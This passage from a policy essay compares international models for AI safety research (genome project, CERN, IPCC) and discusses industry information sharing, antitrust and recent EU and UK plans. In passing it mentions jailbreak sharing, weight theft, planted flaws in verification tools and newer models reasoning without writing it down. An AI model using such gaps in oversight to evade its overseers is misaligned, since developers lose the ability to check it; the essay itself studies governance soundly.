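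There is still a case for publishing eventually. Attackers may have found the same weakness already, outside researchers can't design defences against a method they have never seen, and a company has less reason to fix a problem quickly if nobody else knows about it. These are good arguments for telling the developer first and setting a date for publication.

Six large American companies already share such findings privately. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, and in March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement covering three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists these as weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks; threats, such as people trying to break into a company's systems or manipulate its models; and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help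 make biological weapons.

The companies may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve their safeguards or design better tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) defends this narrow scope, arguing that companies share more when they know exactly what the information is for and don't fear legal or commercial penalties. It reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no examples, so outsiders can't judge how large they were.

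In some ways this arrangement is closer to Germany's original genome policy than to the Bermuda Principles, since a group of companies sees the information before anyone else. Unlike the German companies, which wanted a head start in making products, the Forum's members have agreed not to use the information that way. The bigger weakness is that the Forum includes no Chinese developers and none of the universities and small companies whose models may have the same flaws. The Forum says it wants to bring in other frontier companies and is exploring how to share information with governments.

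### Training methods that also make models more capable

Capability spillover happens when a safety finding also makes AI systems more powerful or easier to misuse. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This can teach a model to avoid harmful answers, but it also makes the model better at doing what users ask, and therefore more valuable.

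If a company discovered another method like this and published it the next day, every developer could use it to make safer models, including developers with hardly any safety staff. Their users would benefit, and the company would lose some of its lead. But the models would also become more capable, which could leave the world worse off if their new abilities created more danger than the method removed. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish this risk from the risk that a rival country catches up. A government that thinks it is ahead may worry mostly about its rival, while someone who fears advanced AI in anyone's hands should worry more about the general advance.

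Secrecy also does harm, because a safety method that only one company knows can't make other companies' models safer. And since a lot of safety work has some commercial value, a company could use the risk of spillover as an excuse to publish almost nothing. It seems reasonable to ask a company that withholds a method to explain to an outside AI expert, with no stake in the outcome, why publishing it would be dangerous.

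Computers could apply the Bermuda rule automatically because they only had to count the letters in a sequence. Deciding whether to share a training method requires someone to estimate how much safer and how much more capable it makes a model, which could easily take longer than a day.

Safety technology doesn't always have this problem. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. AI researchers should look for more inventions that a country would want its rival to have.

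### What rival countries could work on

Bucknall and colleagues examine four areas of AI safety in which countries such as the United States and China might cooperate. They consider the two risks of advancing AI, and also whether a country might reveal sensitive information or a partner might use the project to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software. They judge verification and common protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than evaluations and shared infrastructure, but they don't say countries should avoid the harder two.

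Verification here means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. A reliable way of doing this wouldn't usually improve the model, but it could reveal other secrets, since inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security. A country might also build a hidden flaw into the verification tools that let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by developing the tools openly and paying people to find flaws in them. A rule of early publication would suit this work well.

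Protocols are agreed procedures and definitions, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly contain what everyone already knows, so countries reveal little by working on them together. But Bucknall and colleagues compare only the risks of cooperation, not the benefits. An area may be safe to cooperate on because nothing very important happens there, and evaluations may be worth the extra risk.

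Scientists haven't waited for their governments to settle this before working together. In 2017, China overtook the UK as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of these papers have no foreign co-authors.

### Antitrust law

Companies that share safety findings with competitors also have to consider antitrust law, which in the United States forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Felstead thinks most safety sharing would probably survive this test, but that companies may avoid sharing anyway because a lawsuit would be expensive and its outcome uncertain.

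Uncertainty about antitrust law grew in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what AI companies may do together. New guidelines would help, though private parties could still sue. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement shows that antitrust law doesn't prevent all sharing, at least when companies have lawyers to design the arrangement.

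Agreeing to stop work on new models would be much riskier legally than exchanging test results. If several companies promised to pause whenever one of their models failed a safety test, a court might see this as a plan to limit output, however good their reasons. An existing law keeps courts from automatically condemning joint research, but it excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover a pause.

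Felstead favours a new exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models. Congress passed a similar one for cybersecurity threats in 2015, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a version for AI. Lawmakers would need to write the exemption carefully, because companies that discuss unreleased models could also learn about each other's prices and launch dates.

A company that decides on its own to publish a safety finding faces much less antitrust risk, because it has made no agreement with a competitor. When a finding is safe to release, as most evaluation scores are, publishing it may be easier than sharing it privately, and everyone else can see it.

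## How the model compares with CERN and other institutions

People who want an international AI laboratory usually cite CERN rather than the Human Genome Project. At CERN, near Geneva, physicists smash particles together to find out what matter is made of. About a dozen European countries founded it after the Second World War by signing a convention that limits it to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and bars it from military work.

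Each CERN member contributes according to its national income and the research programmes it joins, as Frazier (2024) explains in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*. Members get no guarantee that CERN will spend the money in their economies. Every member has one vote on the governing council, however much it pays. Several members closed their particle physics laboratories and sent the staff and money to CERN.

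CERN's member countries shared machines because the machines cost too much for one country to build alone. Even the United States gave up on one, the Superconducting Super Collider. The House of Representatives voted to stop funding it in 1992, and Frazier thinks representatives were probably bothered that CERN was working on a similar machine for about an eighth of the price. The genome scientists didn't have to share machines because each laboratory could buy its own sequencers, and the countries pooled their results.

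The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), another common model for AI, does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists summarize the published research on climate change, and then other experts and governments review the drafts. Reviewers submitted more than 142,000 comments on the fifth assessment.

| | Human Genome Project | CERN | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No treaty; scientists' agreements, backed by grant conditions | Convention between governments | United Nations bodies created it; 195 governments run it by consensus |
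| Location | Laboratories in six countries | One main site | No laboratories |
| Funding | Public agencies and a charity paid the laboratories | Members pay by national income | About 25 governments give voluntarily |
| What is shared | DNA sequence, free to everyone | Machines and their data | Assessments of published research |
| How members join | Take on some sequencing and accept the data rules | Sign the convention, with the members' approval | Any UN government can join |
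| End point | Declared complete in 2003 | None | None; a new assessment every six or seven years |

CERN has no fixed endpoint. When physicists complete one experiment, they propose another, and the member states continue to fund the work. An AI safety laboratory could work the same way, which should appeal to alignment researchers because they don't agree on what finishing would mean.

### The AI Safety Project

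*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI Safety Project, a laboratory modelled on CERN and ITER. Leading researchers would work there together, and the project would get access to frontier models through agreements with the companies that own them.

The United States, the UK, AI companies and non-profits would probably have to start the project, because other countries worry less about the risks. Membership would widen later. The project would publish its safety findings, while members could jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

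Ho and colleagues worry that the project they propose might draw safety researchers away from the companies building frontier models, where they can see how the models are made and where someone needs to understand the dangers. To limit this, Ho and colleagues suggest letting company researchers hold a second post at the project.

A network of separate centres would ease this problem. The genome scientists mostly stayed at their own institutions, and safety researchers could too, including those at companies. The pool of potential safety researchers has also grown. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, grew about 20-fold in three years.

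The other worry is that models will leak. A researcher with enough access could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), train an imitation on its answers, or learn how to build another. The company would lose a valuable secret, and a dangerous model might reach people who would misuse it. Ho and colleagues propose limiting membership, dividing up sensitive information and controlling what each researcher can do with a model.

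A network would make a model's weights easier to steal. If ten centres hold the same weights, a thief can target the one with the weakest security. The centres could instead all log in to a model kept at one secure site, but the network would then have a central facility similar to CERN.

### Getting hold of the models

Money and scientists were enough to start sequencing DNA, but a government that wants to study the most capable AI models has to persuade the companies that own them to cooperate, or pass a law that requires it. Ten centres negotiating separately would probably get worse terms than one large institution, though their governments could negotiate together and still keep the centres separate.

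How much access researchers need depends on what they are doing. Ho and colleagues say that people designing tests can often use the same kind of access as paying customers. Interpretability researchers need the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest models. They could use open-weight models such as Qwen3 and Kimi K3, so this part of the research could be organised like sequencing. But older or weaker models may not do the things researchers most need to understand. For example, Lindsey has observed that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

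Computing power is a smaller obstacle to a network. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 required more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which universities can't match. But studying a finished model usually takes far less computing than training one, and the chips don't all have to be in the same place, unlike the parts of a particle collider. Even CERN spreads the analysis of its data over 170 data centres in 36 countries.

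### The case for building from the bottom up

*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, an essay that seems to date from around the start of 2025, compares the Human Genome Project with CERN and prefers CERN's model. Its author, who writes as a basic scientist, divides big science into two types. In top-down projects, such as the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project, governments choose a narrow goal and gather the people to achieve it. In bottom-up projects, such as CERN and the large telescopes, scientists need equipment that none of them can afford, so they band together and ask governments for the money.

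The author thinks AI safety needs the bottom-up type because nobody knows where the danger will come from. If a government or an AI company fixes the goal too early, researchers will get better at one thing and may miss the threat that matters. CERN, by contrast, includes theorists and experimenters from several branches of physics, and even some environmental scientists. A CERN for AI could similarly include mathematicians, economists and psychologists. Researchers would apply to run experiments, and the laboratory would check that each experiment was relevant to safety.

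The essay is pessimistic about achieving this. The large AI companies have the best equipment and increasingly keep their work secret, while independent researchers mostly make do with models about the size of GPT-2, released in 2019. There is no shared goal and little basic science. The author expects a serious accident, a contest between countries or an engineering breakthrough to lead to a top-down project first.

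To avoid that, the author would start with a few basic scientists, engineers and policy people working together on a narrow problem, such as one assumption in a company's argument that its model is safe. If enough of these groups formed, they would learn each other's language, begin to share resources and eventually be able to ask for something on CERN's scale. AI may be moving too fast for this. The author answers that shared computers and data would save time, and that dedicated organisations could speed up the most promising work. That may not be enough, given that the author also thinks academics are unlikely to mobilise across disciplines at the moment.

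The Human Genome Project doesn't fit the top-down type very well. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who ran the University of California, Santa Cruz, invited about a dozen scientists there in 1985 to discuss sequencing the genome. He had been involved in plans for a giant telescope and wondered why biology had nothing as ambitious. The government did push the project, as the Department of Energy took up the idea in 1986, when many biologists still disliked it. But scientists had proposed it, debated it among themselves and later wrote the rules on sharing data. Similarly, CERN wasn't purely a scientists' project, because governments had to negotiate its convention.

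The essay is right that the genome project had a much narrower goal than CERN, and its argument depends only on that claim. Its advice to start small fits the genome project's history, since the habit of releasing data early came from a small group of worm biologists. AI safety researchers could start the same way without deciding whether they want an institution like CERN.

### Frazier's case for an IPCC

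Frazier, a law professor, agrees that research on AI's risks should be international. He argues that individual countries lack the money and experts, and tend to want research to help their own industries. The National AI Research Resource, a US plan to give researchers computing power, would have cost $2.6 billion to set up and nearly $1 billion a year to run. Its supporters promoted it partly as a way to keep America competitive.

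But he thinks a CERN for AI is unlikely to work. CERN's founders were neighbours with similar aims, they agreed on what the laboratory was for, and its discoveries had little military or commercial use. Governments treat AI as a source of both power and profit. The United States has tried to keep advanced chips out of China and has pressed the Netherlands and Japan to help. Countries that see AI this way won't close their own AI laboratories to staff an international one.

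Frazier also says that a CERN for AI would need many more members than CERN had at the start, because a small group couldn't supply enough money and expertise. The genome project is some evidence against this, since laboratories in six countries did the sequencing and two funders paid for most of it. Frontier AI costs far more than sequencing did, but a few rich countries could afford a serious safety laboratory.

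Frazier thinks an IPCC for AI is more feasible. Experts would meet at fixed intervals, review the latest research and agree on what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. No country would have to hand over chips or models. He expects that taking part in the process would make governments more likely to act on the results. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped bring about the UN's climate treaty.

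He admits that the IPCC has weaknesses AI experts shouldn't copy. Its authors work unpaid, and AI experts have many better-paid options. When the Trump administration withdrew US funding in 2017, the panel lost nearly half its annual operating budget. A report every six or seven years would also be too infrequent for a technology that changes every few months. Bengio has since led a faster version, the International AI Safety Report, which first came out in January 2025.

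A panel like this can only assess research that others have done. Ho and colleagues, who also propose one, point out that a recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and that in 2023 there was relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI. An IPCC for AI would therefore be a good way to tell governments what scientists know, but it would do little to add to that knowledge. A network of safety laboratories would produce research for the panel to assess, so the panel competes with the genome model less than Frazier's comparison suggests.

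### Two plans for a CERN for AI

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage wants a much larger collaboration than the AI Safety Project, which he helped to propose when he worked at OpenAI. A small but growing group of companies and countries would first design highly secure chips and data centres, then pool their safety research and agree on a plan for building more powerful systems. After that, they would build AI well beyond human intelligence and finally share its benefits with the world.

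Joint safety research is the second of these four steps. In Brundage's description, companies would let their competitors' experts attack their models to find weaknesses. Outside scientists would do interpretability research on the newest models without being able to take them away. AI systems would do much of the safety research, under human supervision, and the public would help decide how much risk was acceptable.

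Brundage gives two practical reasons for merging the efforts. The best security engineer and the best safety engineer may now work for different companies, and neither may work for the company with the most capable model. He also argues that a single project with a big lead could slow down when it needed to, which a company in a close race can't do. He acknowledges difficulties, including military uses, bureaucracy and the lack of trust between the United States and China, and says he isn't sure this is the right plan.

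The order of the steps is sensible, but a project that had already gathered the world's best chips and engineers would be under great pressure to take the third step even if the second hadn't worked. Governments could stop after the second step and still have most of what Ho and colleagues wanted, with better security. Brundage's plan is also about as far from the Bermuda Principles as a cooperative project can get. He would consider keeping some discoveries from the project's own staff, so that one defector couldn't reveal everything.

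*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European institution and estimates its cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. That is several times what the US government spent on the Human Genome Project in thirteen years. The members would be European countries and trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. The institution would study interpretability and reliability, but also build cutting-edge systems, develop applications and work on hardware. Petropoulos and colleagues hope it would make Europe more competitive and AI more trustworthy.

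Despite its name, the "CERN for AI" proposal would not copy CERN's way of doing research. It would follow the American ARPA agencies, which give programme directors money and a lot of freedom to fund outside teams. Universities and companies would do some of the research where they are, and in-house teams would handle work that needs tight security or close collaboration. This is a reasonable answer to leaks, and it would let a genome-style network and a central laboratory exist side by side. But only part of the €30–35 billion would go to safety research, and an institution that hopes to compete at the frontier would constantly face capability spillover.

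### Whether research is what's missing

All these proposals assume that the world needs more safety research. One might object that it needs enforcement more. Companies already know how to report accidents and let outsiders test their models before release, and a new laboratory like CERN wouldn't make an unwilling company do either. A safety project also wouldn't have the power over companies that the genome funders had over the laboratories they paid.

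This is a good objection to treating research as a substitute for regulation, but research is lacking too. In a letter to the British prime minister dated 29 November 2026, the leaders of the UK AI Security Institute wrote that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. A government could ban any model whose developer can't show that it is safe, but someone would still have to work out what evidence would show that.

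### Plans in late 2026

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a European CERN for AI, but the EU's largest recent plan is for computing power. In July 2026 the EU invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", huge data centres for training AI, with the aim of rivalling the United States and China. The headline figure was €30 billion, close to what Petropoulos and colleagues wanted for their laboratory, but Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion of it was committed. Safety researchers would benefit if the EU reserved some of the computing time for them, though they would still need access to the models.

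Britain is seeking an agreement on rules. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors.

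Joint safety research isn't one of the four, which is strange because the first guardrail also requires AI to do "what we want", and according to the institute's letter, nobody knows how to ensure that. Burnham did offer other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which is also due to publish details of new international standards. If those countries set up their own testing centres and used the same standards, they would have something like the genome project's network, but for evaluations. The closest equivalent for alignment research is still the institute's Alignment Project.

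Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. All six of the genome project's countries belong to the G20, so their governments will at least be at its meetings. Joint research could begin before they all agreed, just as the sequencing began years before China joined. But American and Chinese companies own most of the frontier models, and the researchers would soon have to ask them for access.
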